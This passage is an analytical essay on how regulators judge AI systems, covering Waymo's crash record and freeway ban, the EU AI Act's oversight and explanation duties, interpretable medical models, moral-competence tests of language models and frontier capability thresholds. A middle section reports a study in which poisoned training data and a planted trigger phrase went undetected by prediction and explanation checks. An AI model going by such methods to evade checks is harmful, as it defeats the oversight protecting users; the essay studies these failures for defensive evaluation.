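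Waymo produced this analysis itself, so these choices deserve scrutiny. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.56, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower. Waymo publishes its data and has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals.

*Rise of the machines* (2026), an independent study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reached a similar result using a different method, which excluded Waymo crashes so minor that a reasonable person wouldn't have told the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer reportable crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The difference in reportable crashes ranged from 76%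 fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS couldn't calculate rates for other companies because they didn't disclose their mileage.

Neither comparison uses the careful and competent driver. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive people because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. Under the British draft, the comparison should be with British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, so Waymo's baseline wouldn't satisfy it. Still, Waymo's injury crash rate is less than a fifth of the average driver's, so careful drivers would have to be more than five times as safe as average to beat Waymo on this measure.

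The mileage is much weaker evidence about deaths. At the 2024 American rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, about three people would have died in ordinary driving over Waymo's distance. If nobody had died in crashes involving Waymo's cars, the 3/*n* rule would put the upper limit at 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, barely below the national rate. But Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it considers the mileage too small for a significant result. If each of its three or so most serious crashes had killed one person, the upper limit would be about 2.9. The national rate is also only a rough comparison for a fleet that drives mostly on city streets.

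The drop in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths too. Waymo also simulated fatal human crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But people caused these crashes, so simulating them can't reveal a kind of fatal mistake that only a driverless car would make.

The 3/*n* rule and the crash comparison also treat the fleet as one unchanging driver. Waymo pools miles from successive versions of its software. This is reasonable for estimating the service's overall effect, but the pooled miles are weaker evidence about a newly released version.

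### The freeway ban

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, the Associated Press reports in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). A day later, another Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

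The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations before they can return. Waymo said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It then paused freeway rides in its other markets but kept operating on ordinary streets.

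Waymo filed two recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, on 19 November. One concerned closed freeway lanes and covered the entire fleet of 4,488 cars. Waymo's filing listed eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, as Rivers reports. At the end of the month, the company had no final remedy except keeping its cars off freeways. The other recall concerned people directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had already updated its software for it. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision after a Waymo followed an officer's directions and something then briefly obstructed the officer.

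### Whether a good average should settle the matter

The Governors Highway Safety Association represents state road safety offices. Its chief executive, Jonathan Adkins, said in July that regulators should judge these cars by "consistent data collected over millions of miles" and not by "a single viral video", as Smart Cities Dive reports. He has a strong case on ordinary streets. Taking Waymo off those streets because one car behaved absurdly would send many passengers back to human drivers, who have about five times as many injury crashes.

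That average can't answer the freeway question because it excludes freeways. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles to analyse them separately. Even if the average included them, an injury rate wouldn't count a car that drove through a work zone and happened to miss everyone. Both incidents would be failures under the British principles on roadworks and emergency services, which shows an advantage of testing behaviour as well as outcomes.

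The eleven closed-lane incidents are better compared with the number of closures the cars met than with the size of the fleet. The failure rate would be about 0.1% if the cars met 10,000 closures and 11% if they met 100. Cars running the same software can also fail together, as three did on Route 101. The danger falls mainly on road workers, who gain little from fewer collisions at city intersections. The British draft says that better road safety overall should not come at the expense of any group of road users.

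The traffic break is harder to interpret. A person who sees patrol cars spread across the lanes and slow down knows that the police want everyone to stay behind. A car that tries to pass them seems not to grasp the situation, perhaps because it failed to recognise them as police, or because it recognised them but applied its ordinary method for overtaking slow traffic. The first fault makes the car a danger around any police vehicle, while the second might also lead it to overtake the escort of a wide load. Asking what the car failed to understand, in the sense of what its internal model lacked, therefore helps a regulator predict where else it will go wrong.

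Regulators can address rare failures by restricting the conditions in which a car may drive and by testing the rare case. California restricted the conditions when it closed freeways to Waymo, and its demand for evidence on construction zones amounts to requiring a test of the rare case. A regulator could stage closures with different signs, cones, lighting and road layouts. If the car stayed out of all 300 closures chosen at random from a realistic range, its true failure rate would probably be below 1% per closure. A regulator could check for the hand-signal fault with a paired test like the one with warfarin. An officer would signal the car to wait in both versions, and in one of them a van would pass between the officer and the car. The car should wait both times.

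This approach requires no view about what the car understands, but its fixes have a poor record of lasting. Waymo had paused freeway rides in several cities in May to improve how its cars handled construction zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that an earlier recall had also followed incidents in which Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway works. NHTSA is separately investigating the company's cars for passing stopped school buses, and most of those violations came after Waymo said it had deployed a remedy. Fixing the cases that have already gone wrong evidently doesn't guarantee good behaviour in similar ones.

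Restrictions also work only for conditions that someone can identify in advance. A map shows where the freeways are, but an officer may direct traffic at any junction. California's April rules partly address this by letting local emergency officials declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave within two minutes, so the car doesn't have to detect the problem itself. Such a zone would be much less useful for a traffic break, which moves along the road and may be over in minutes.

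The other answer is to demand evidence of how the system handles unfamiliar situations. Waymo's cars can request more information from a remote worker in an uncommon situation, but this helps only if the car detects that it needs help. A regulator could test the car on police operations and road layouts that the company hasn't seen, and score whether it slows down, stays back or requests help. The score should also penalise needless stops, since a car that stops for anything unusual could block an ambulance.

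The company could also use the car's records to show whether it failed to detect the cones or detected them and drove in anyway. It could then state, before further tests, which other layouts the repair should cover. Correct predictions would show that its engineers had found the cause rather than just taught the car one more special case. This would be modest evidence about mechanism, and it would fit in the safety case that California already requires.

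The DMV was right to impose the ban without waiting for any of this, because repeated entries into work zones were reason enough. The ban may make freeways less safe if Waymo's cars are otherwise safer than human drivers there, but the published comparison can't show whether they are. Waymo has announced fixes before, so the DMV should lift the ban only if Waymo shows that its new fix works both on the closures where its cars failed last time and on closures its engineers didn't have in mind.

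## The EU AI Act and the requirement that people understand the system

The European Union's AI Act requires that the people around a system it calls high-risk be able to understand it well enough to interpret its output, overrule it and explain decisions based on it. The Act doesn't require anyone to show that the system itself understands anything. Regulators in Britain and California, by contrast, judge self-driving cars mainly by how they drive.

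The Act treats two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. The second is AI in products, such as medical devices, that already need an outside safety assessment. The company that develops a system is usually its "provider", and an organisation that uses it is a "deployer". A hospital that used a triage assistant to decide which arriving patients to see first would be a deployer.

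### Who sets the performance levels

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. It must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds that the provider itself sets beforehand.

In the European Commission's published text, Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no number. The provider declares the level in the instructions for use, and the Commission is responsible for encouraging benchmarks and measurement methods. According to Recital 74, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

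The state of the art includes other AI systems, so a system may be compared with them as well as with people. If the best triage systems on the market missed 8% of emergencies, a provider could argue that 9% was close to the state of the art, even if nurses missed only 5%. A regulator could answer that the intended purpose, deciding who can safely wait, calls for at least a nurse's standard. The Act doesn't settle this. It is also inexact about robustness, requiring systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in these provisions.

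A single required score could not suit every use the Act covers, and some systems are hard to score at all. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, note that AI built for one task has a clear target to evaluate and a limited range of inputs. A general-purpose model has neither, and its benchmark scores often have little to do with its performance on a real task. They recommend regulating uses instead of models. Annex III does that, although the Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models.

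### The first standard and the new dates

More detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards, which the Commission requests from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. The Commission reviews each standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, publication creates a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume that a provider who follows the standard meets the matching legal requirements.

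The first reference to a harmonised standard appeared in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). EN 18286 covers how a provider manages quality. EVS, the Estonian standards body, calls it one of the first building blocks and says other standards will cover areas including risk management, cybersecurity and logging. A provider could fully comply with EN 18286 without learning how many emergencies a triage system may miss.

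The standards are late, and slides published by the Council of the EU show the deadline moving from April 2025 to August 2026, with delivery projected for late 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that, to save time, a standard could skip its final vote if an earlier consultation had a positive outcome. The committee would then deal with any comments in the next version, so a bad test that a patients' group spotted in a draft might become official before it was fixed. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness matters because a committee that writes a test for triage also has to decide which errors are tolerable.

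The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly so that companies would have standards to follow, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains. The amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July and set these dates:

| Systems | High-risk rules apply from |
| --- | --- |
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
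| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

For other systems already on the market when the rules start, the rules apply only if the design changes significantly afterwards. A private hospital could therefore buy a triage system in November 2027 and use it for years without the provider having to meet Article 15.

### What overseers have to understand

Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the tested accuracy, any known circumstances that could reduce it and, when appropriate, the results for particular groups of people. They must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so the article doesn't require every system to have that ability.

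Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system in use. The provider must supply it in a form that enables them, as far as is appropriate, to:

- "properly understand" its relevant capacities and limitations, and notice when something goes wrong
- remember that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output, which is called automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output
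- stop the system safely.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for uses such as policing and border control.

An overseer can do all this without knowing how a neural network computes its answer. Article 14 requires understanding in the sense of observable abilities, but the overseer must have them, not the AI. As under the Mental Capacity Act, knowing a fact isn't enough if the person can't use it. For example, a nurse may correctly state that the AI assistant does badly with patients on blood thinners and still approve its advice for one of them.

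*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) treats awareness of automation bias and a proper understanding of the system's limits as parts of effective oversight. A regulator could measure both by having nurses read the instructions for an AI system, review 100 new cases and mark the recommendations they thought were wrong. If the system had made 10 mistakes, and the nurses caught 7 while wrongly rejecting 3 good recommendations, their understanding would be of some benefit to patients. If nurses who hadn't read the instructions did just as well, the instructions would not have improved the nurses' ability to spot mistakes.

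But the Act doesn't set a pass mark for people either. The omnibus also weakened Article 4, a general duty about staff's knowledge of AI. Providers and deployers must support their staff in developing this knowledge, but they don't have to guarantee any specific level.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives people the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It applies when a deployer relies on a system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also think the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Commission's original proposal had no such right, as AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points out.

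Suppose a hospital's system puts a man with chest pain at the back of the queue. The hospital could explain that the system rated him as low urgency and that a nurse accepted the rating, but it is unclear whether that would be enough. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. To challenge the decision, the man would at least need to know which facts lowered his rating, in case the hospital had recorded one wrongly. A patient who consults an assistant at home probably has no right to an explanation under this article of the Act, because she makes the decision herself.

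The right in Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*, and the omnibus didn't change that date. But it postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so probably no one can use the right before December 2027.

### London's argument from drugs

None of these articles clearly requires anybody to know why a system works. The philosopher Alex John London argued against such a requirement in medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. They were right to use both drugs because both had worked in practice. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so insisting on an explanation can lead doctors to choose a treatment that makes sense over one that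 works. London would still have regulators validate a system for a specific task and confine it to that task.

Heart medicine has a grim example of a plausible explanation leading to a harmful treatment. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack signal a higher risk of death, so doctors gave patients drugs to suppress them. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this in the late 1980s, more patients died on two of the drugs than on a placebo.

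The comparison with drugs has a weak point, though. A drug trial gives some patients the drug and compares their outcomes with those of the other patients, whereas an accuracy test usually compares a model's predictions with the outcomes of patients whom doctors treated without the model.

### The model that rated asthma patients as low risk

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Rich Caruana and colleagues described how researchers in the 1990s trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model, which learnt readable rules, learnt that asthma lowered the risk. The pattern was real because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

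Here is an invented version with numbers:

| Pneumonia patients | Deaths per 1,000 with usual care | Deaths per 1,000 if sent home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With asthma | 60 | 250 |
| Without asthma | 110 | 150 |

The training data contain only the middle column, so a model that learns them well will rate asthma patients as safer. Testing it on new patients from the same hospitals will confirm the rating, and so will shadow deployment, because those patients also get usual care. The mistake shows up only when a hospital starts sending people home based on the model's ratings. A randomised trial of that policy would expose it, but some patients might die before it did.

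London can fairly reply that predicting deaths under usual care is one task and choosing whom to send home is another, and that nobody had validated the model for the second. But somebody has to notice the difference, and in this case the readable rule revealed it. The project also had a more accurate neural network, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it might have learnt the same pattern and others that nobody had spotted.

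Caruana and colleagues offered a model that adds up a separate contribution from each fact about the patient, plus some contributions from pairs of facts:

risk score = *f₁*(age) + *f₂*(asthma) + … + *f₁₂*(age, asthma) + …

Doctors can view each factor's contribution to the risk score as a graph and correct any that would be dangerous to act on. The model predicted deaths about as well as the best black-box methods tested. A doctor still had to know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, since the graph shows only that asthma lowers the score.

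A paired test like the one with warfarin would have found this fault too. A tester could change "no asthma" to "asthma" and see the predicted risk fall, and with only a few dozen recorded facts, she could test them all. With free text, she would have to think of asthma before she could test it. One sentence in the Article 13 instructions, explaining that the scores describe patients who received usual care, would help the overseer a lot. A doctor who knew that could overrule the model without knowing how it works internally.

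### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for models that people can read directly, which is a stronger demand than good instructions. Many companies instead attach a second, simpler model to explain the first. Rudin objects that this explanation must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the original model, the original would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases misdescribes it in the other 10%.

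She also denied that interpretable models are usually less accurate than black boxes, at least when the data consist of meaningful recorded facts. Three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts. She suggested that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well.

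Even someone who agrees with London can easily accept that rule, because it gives up no accuracy. The pneumonia model is an ideal case for it. The rule helps much less with a triage assistant that must interpret whatever a patient types, because no readable model is known to match a large language model at that task. The assistant's written reasons can't take the place of a readable model, since its advice may contradict them, as ChatGPT Health's did.

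### Certifying explanations as well as predictions

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, argue that accuracy tests can't be enough. Their proof, published in August, compares two models that are identical except that the second gives a weight *W* to an extra input *v*:

*s′*(*x*) = *s*(*x*) + *W* · *v*(*x*)

If *v* is zero throughout the test data, the models give the same answers, so every statistic computed from those answers also matches. If *v* becomes 1 in use, the second model's answers can flip. In a demonstration with *W* = 8, its accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.41. Anyone who could inspect how each model used its inputs would have seen the difference beforehand.

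The proof is correct, but it doesn't support the conclusion drawn from it, that detecting the fault requires access to the model's structure. It covers only tests in which *v* stays at zero. A tester who sets *v* to 1 will see the answer change without looking inside the model. The theorem shows only that test data can't reveal how a model reacts to something the data leave out, which was also the problem with the talking toy. Access to the structure is valuable when nobody can guess what to test.

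The experiments are more informative. In one, the researchers trained a simple text model on 30,066 Telegram messages about war to predict which would be forwarded most. They then poisoned the training data by planting a rare cue in some of the popular messages. With the heaviest poisoning, the model wrongly rated 88% of the attacker's messages as popular, up from 28%. Its accuracy on matching validation data rose from 0.73 to 0.89, because the cue made the task easier. A provider watching only that figure would have thought the model was improving.

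The researchers also measured how far the model's reliance on different pieces of text had moved from a trusted reference. This measure rose from 0.10 to 0.18 and had a correlation of 0.79 with the attack's success. Article 15 requires providers to guard against data poisoning where appropriate, so this warning sign could be useful. But Shakhovska and colleagues set the limit for the measure at 0.20 elsewhere in the paper, so the poisoned model would have passed.

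The method did worse on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. A planted trigger phrase came to work almost every time, while the prediction checks hardly changed. The explanation check, which the researchers ran on messages without the trigger, also missed it. They report this as a limitation of the method. The measure was also unstable for this model, staying at or above 0.20 even without an attack, so a regulator who enforced the limit would have rejected sound versions too.

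A regulator could reasonably require the provider of a model with a manageable list of inputs, like the pneumonia model, to show how each input affects the score. Providers can't yet certify a triage assistant built on a language model in this way. A provider worried about poisoning would do better to control who can change the training data and to pay outsiders to look for triggers.

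## Tests of moral competence in language models

A hospital can check a model's predictions about pneumonia by seeing which patients die, but no later event shows whether it was right to give a donated liver to one patient rather than another. People therefore judge that kind of decision largely by the reasons for it. If claims about what a model understands should count in any decision to deploy AI, they should count when the model will be used for moral choices like this. The philosopher Matthew Brophy thinks regulators can do without such claims even in these cases.

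### Ten functional criteria

Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, argues that nobody needs to show that a language model has genuine moral understanding before deploying it. He assumes it has none. His standard is whether the system reliably behaves much as a human moral agent would, which includes responding to relevant facts, accepting correction and giving satisfactory explanations. He cites Dennett's "competence without comprehension" in support. Critics might call this moral fakery, like an actor playing a virtuous person. Brophy accepts the comparison, provided the actor reliably does what a virtuous person would do.

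He proposes ten criteria:

1. **Moral concordance:** its behaviour fits widely accepted moral principles.
2. **Context sensitivity:** it responds to the morally relevant details of a situation.
3. **Normative integrity:** it keeps to a defined set of values and resists bias.
4. **Metaethical awareness:** it acknowledges uncertainty and reasonable disagreement.
5. **Systemic resilience:** it still behaves well under attack or stress.
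6. **Trustworthiness:** its record on the other criteria justifies relying on it.
7. **Corrigibility:** people can correct it.
8. **Partial transparency:** it gives useful, if incomplete, insight into its decisions.
9. **Functional autonomy:** it can do morally important tasks without constant supervision.
10. **Moral imagination:** it finds sound responses to new dilemmas and can criticise bad norms.

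An answer meets the standard of moral concordance if it falls within the range that people can defend ethically, even if most people would answer differently. Brophy suggests having experts rate a system's answers to real or simulated dilemmas. In one of his cases, a self-driving bus's brakes fail and it must hit either five jaywalking students or a woman with a baby. If the experts think both choices are defensible, every system passes and the case is useless as a test. If the experts disagree, someone has to decide how many must accept an answer for it to pass, and Brophy sets no figure.

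Brophy would measure corrigibility by how quickly and effectively the system changes after feedback or retraining. If the bus closes its doors too soon on passengers in wheelchairs and the company corrects this, a tester could check whether it also waits for a blind passenger, and whether it now waits too long for everyone else. Brophy doesn't say how far a correction ought to spread. It also matters who makes the corrections, because a bus that accepted them from any passenger would be easy to hijack.

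Partial transparency is the most contentious of the ten. Brophy accepts what he calls "sound confabulation", an explanation composed after the decision that justifies it well but may not describe what caused it. He would rate explanations for clarity, consistency and usefulness, and he notes that people often justify their moral judgments after the fact too. But he also wants developers to use these explanations to find "moral bugs", and confabulated explanations are poorly suited to that. If the bus reports a passenger for theft because of racial bias in its training data, a persuasive account of the passenger's furtive movements will make the bias harder to find.

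Brophy calls the criteria aspirational and concedes that the tools for measuring them are immature. The criteria also have no pass marks, so they don't yet amount to a competence standard.

### The DeepMind roadmap

Haas and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and several universities, want stronger evidence. Their paper, *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. Performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, and competence means doing so on the basis of morally relevant considerations, according to UAB Reporter (2026), which is published by the university of co-author and philosopher Joshua May.

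The first problem the roadmap raises is imitation, which it calls the facsimile problem. Models are trained on the well-known dilemmas and the commentary on them, so a thoughtful answer may only reproduce someone else's thinking. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) states that nothing in a language model's architecture guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer presents. The roadmap therefore calls for new questions designed to defeat imitation. One involves artificial insemination and a complicated family tree, which a model relying on surface resemblance might mistake for a case of incest.

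The second worry is that whether one fact matters to a moral question can depend on the others. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but usually not when the lie protects a surprise party. Haas and colleagues want testers to vary each scenario by adding or removing both morally relevant and irrelevant facts, and to repeat it in different wordings and formats.

The third problem is pluralism, since moral norms vary between cultures and between fields such as medicine and law. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe it instead as a model's capacity to answer from several incompatible moral viewpoints without a stable one of its own. A model used worldwide may need several viewpoints, but a tester who sees its answer change then has to work out whether it was adapting to a culture or being inconsistent. Haas and colleagues suggest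 an international effort to write tests for particular cultures, and don't think a clever test can solve the problem.

### Changing one fact at a time

A test of moral competence could describe a woman who has asked the hospital to send her scan results to her son. The results show that her cancer has returned, and he asks an AI system whether he may wait a week before telling her.

| Version | Detail | Expected answer |
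| --- | --- | --- |
| A | She has said she wants no results until after a family wedding on Saturday. The letter came on Monday. | He may wait |
| B | She has said she wants to hear any result at once. The letter came on Monday. | He should tell her now |
| C | The same as A, but the letter came on Tuesday. | He may wait |

B differs from A only in what she wants, which is the only morally relevant change in the set, and C differs from A only in the day. A system that always favours honesty gets only B right, and one that always defers to the son gets only A and C right. A system that tossed a coin for each answer would get all three right one time in eight, so the tester needs many such sets. As with the warfarin pairs and the "use or weigh" part of capacity law, the relevant information has to affect the answer.

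The day would become relevant if she had to decide about surgery by Monday night, so no type of fact can be labelled irrelevant in every case. The tester could also leave out her wishes and see whether the system asks about them. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, criticise existing tests for relying on prepackaged scenarios and for not checking whether models notice missing information.

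Suppose instead that the patient has said nothing, and that in her community relatives customarily hear bad news first and decide when to pass it on. Some people think the custom matters, while others think a patient's right to know doesn't depend on it. A tester can't write an answer key for this version without taking a side, but could check whether the system acknowledges the disagreement.

### How stable models' moral judgments are

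In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked four models who was at fault in 2,939 personal conflicts posted on Reddit. They then changed how each story was told or how they asked for the verdict.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
| --- | --- |
| Small edits, such as an irrelevant extra sentence | 7.5% |
| Retelling the story from another point of view | 24.3% |
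| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the same instructions to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| Letting the model answer freely, with no list of verdicts | 55.0% |

When the researchers asked the same question three times, the answers differed in 8.3% of cases, so the small edits made no detectable difference. The 55% is probably an overestimate of how often models changed their verdicts, because another model had to sort the free-form answers into categories, two people who sorted a sample agreed only 66% of the time, and many of the answers blamed nobody in particular. Retelling a story in the third person may also legitimately change how much a reader trusts the narrator, but moving the instructions is not a legitimate reason for a different verdict.

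Verdicts changed most often in ambiguous cases. When the researchers altered the story or how it was told, the models changed 54% of their verdicts that nobody was at fault, but 8.9% of their verdicts that the other party was at fault. These models are now old, but four models that reason before answering also changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the researchers altered how they asked for them.

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, tested 16 models, including some from the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 series. In one of their 14 dilemmas, a repairman could rob a store to pay for surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability. American commercial models agreed 40% of the time that he should rob it, but rejected the claim that he should not 98% of the time. In the one direct comparison of a model with and without reasoning, Grok 4.1's apparent support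 for the action varied less with reasoning, by about 20 percentage points across four phrasings of the dilemmas instead of 47.

The models had to agree or disagree before giving any reasons, and human coders found that in 13% of a sample of 198 responses the reasons contradicted the answer. Most of these contradictory responses came from small open models. The robbery figures therefore may not reliably show what the models would advise in a longer reply, but they still matter if software acts on the one-word answer.

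Another test of stable values is whether a model's choices fit any ranking. If it judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it should judge A worse than C. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, had five models compare violations of seven moral principles, such as fairness and loyalty. Each model made all 21 pairwise comparisons at six levels of severity and in two orders, giving 60 sets of comparisons across the five models.

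In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices fitted a single ranking. Coin tosses would produce a ranking in only about one set in 400, since there are 7! = 5,040 possible rankings and 2²¹ ways to settle 21 comparisons. But when Wasson and colleagues swapped which violation came first in each pair, the ranking or its inconsistencies changed in 26 of 30 cases. Two neighbouring violations changing places was enough to count as a change, but in one case physical harm moved from the worst of the seven violations to the second least bad in Grok's ranking. The researchers also had to run the models without reasoning to get the probabilities they needed.

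Averaging hid nearly all of this. When each model's results were averaged over all its sets, four of the five models seemed to share almost the same sensible ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. A regulator who saw only the averages would have thought those models had settled priorities.

Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, they had eight newer models list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, with and without distractions such as an unrelated chat history. Each model's lists for the two versions of a case had an average similarity between 0.80 and 0.86, where 1 is the maximum, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. This is good evidence that the distractions didn't greatly change the lists, but weaker evidence that the models kept every important feature,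 because a list that drops one item out of ten will still look very similar.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, asked models to write marking guides for moral dilemmas. Guides from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the points in guides by professional philosophers, but Mistral 7B, a small and old model, also covered 86%. By far the more likely explanation seems to be that listing considerations is much easier than applying them, rather than that small models reason about morality nearly as well as the best ones. The instability of the models' verdicts fits this explanation.

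Developers can also train a model to be more consistent without improving its judgment. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that swapping the order of the options flipped 14.3% of a model's verdicts before training and 6.6% after. But when each party to the same conflict told the story, the model still sided with whoever was telling it in 44% of cases, compared with 45.3% before training.

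A test can also be too easy for a model to recognise. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, found that models treated people more fairly when the text explicitly stated their demographic group than when the model had to infer it. In real job applications, a model often has to infer the group, so a fairness test with explicit labels may overstate how fairly the model will treat applicants.

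All these experiments lack a good human baseline. People's moral judgments also shift with wording and order, and Wasson and colleagues say it is unsettled whether models are worse in this respect. Before letting a system advise on transplants, a regulator should test it and the committees that now make these decisions on the same reworded cases.

### Whether Brophy and the roadmap disagree about deployment

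Haas and colleagues and Brophy disagree less than their language suggests. Haas and colleagues define competence by the reasons behind an answer, but the tests they propose examine only behaviour, so a system with no understanding in Searle's sense could pass them all. Brophy requires the system to respond to morally relevant details. A system that gave the same advice whatever the mother had asked for would fail by either account.

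Haas and colleagues also defend competence partly on grounds Brophy could accept. UAB Reporter quotes them as saying it is likely to be "the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale", which is a claim about predictive validity. The experiments support this claim. Experts who rated one answer to each dilemma, as Brophy suggests, would have missed most of the instability described above. So the main dispute is over how demanding a behavioural test must be, and adding the roadmap's tests would improve Brophy's criteria.

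Researchers disagree about whether an explanation must give the actual reason for a decision. Suppose a system passes over a patient for a liver and the hospital tells him that his chance of survival was too low, but the system actually based its decision on his postcode. Brophy holds that a sound justification can be legitimate even if it played no part in the decision. Haas and colleagues think public trust depends on showing how and why a model responds as it does. They are right, because the patient can't challenge a reason he never hears. A regulator could check the stated reason by changing first the postcode and then the chance of survival, to see which one affects the decision. This test doesn't require proof that the system understands fairness.

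On current evidence, a system that lists considerations for a transplant committee is much easier to justify than one that chooses the patient. Zhu and Lazar found that points appearing only in the models' marking guides outnumbered those appearing only in the philosophers' guides by more than two to one, so a committee might learn something from such a list. Before a system could choose the patient, someone would have to decide which facts should count, such as whether past drinking should lower a patient's priority. Doctors and the public disagree about that, and a developer shouldn't settle it by writing the answer key.

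## Capability thresholds for the most advanced models

Developers of the most advanced models have to check whether a model is good enough for its intended use and also whether it is too good at something dangerous, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that sets capability thresholds and describes what the company will do when a model reaches one. The companies wrote these frameworks voluntarily, but according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, the frameworks served as a foundation for the EU AI Act and for laws in California and New York.

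### Three companies' frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes four kinds of AI system that call for stronger safeguards:

1. A system that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.
2. A system that could stand in for the few world-leading experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind.
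3. A system with enough access and skill that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe.
4. A system that could replace, or dramatically speed up, top research teams in fields such as AI itself.

The policy attaches no test score to any of these thresholds, and Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed one. In 2024 it stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, because they could miss new risks or be too strict, and began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The FDA's proposal for medical devices would instead have manufacturers set the pass mark before testing. Anthropic can adopt a better test as soon as one exists, but it can also choose its evidence after seeing how the model performs.

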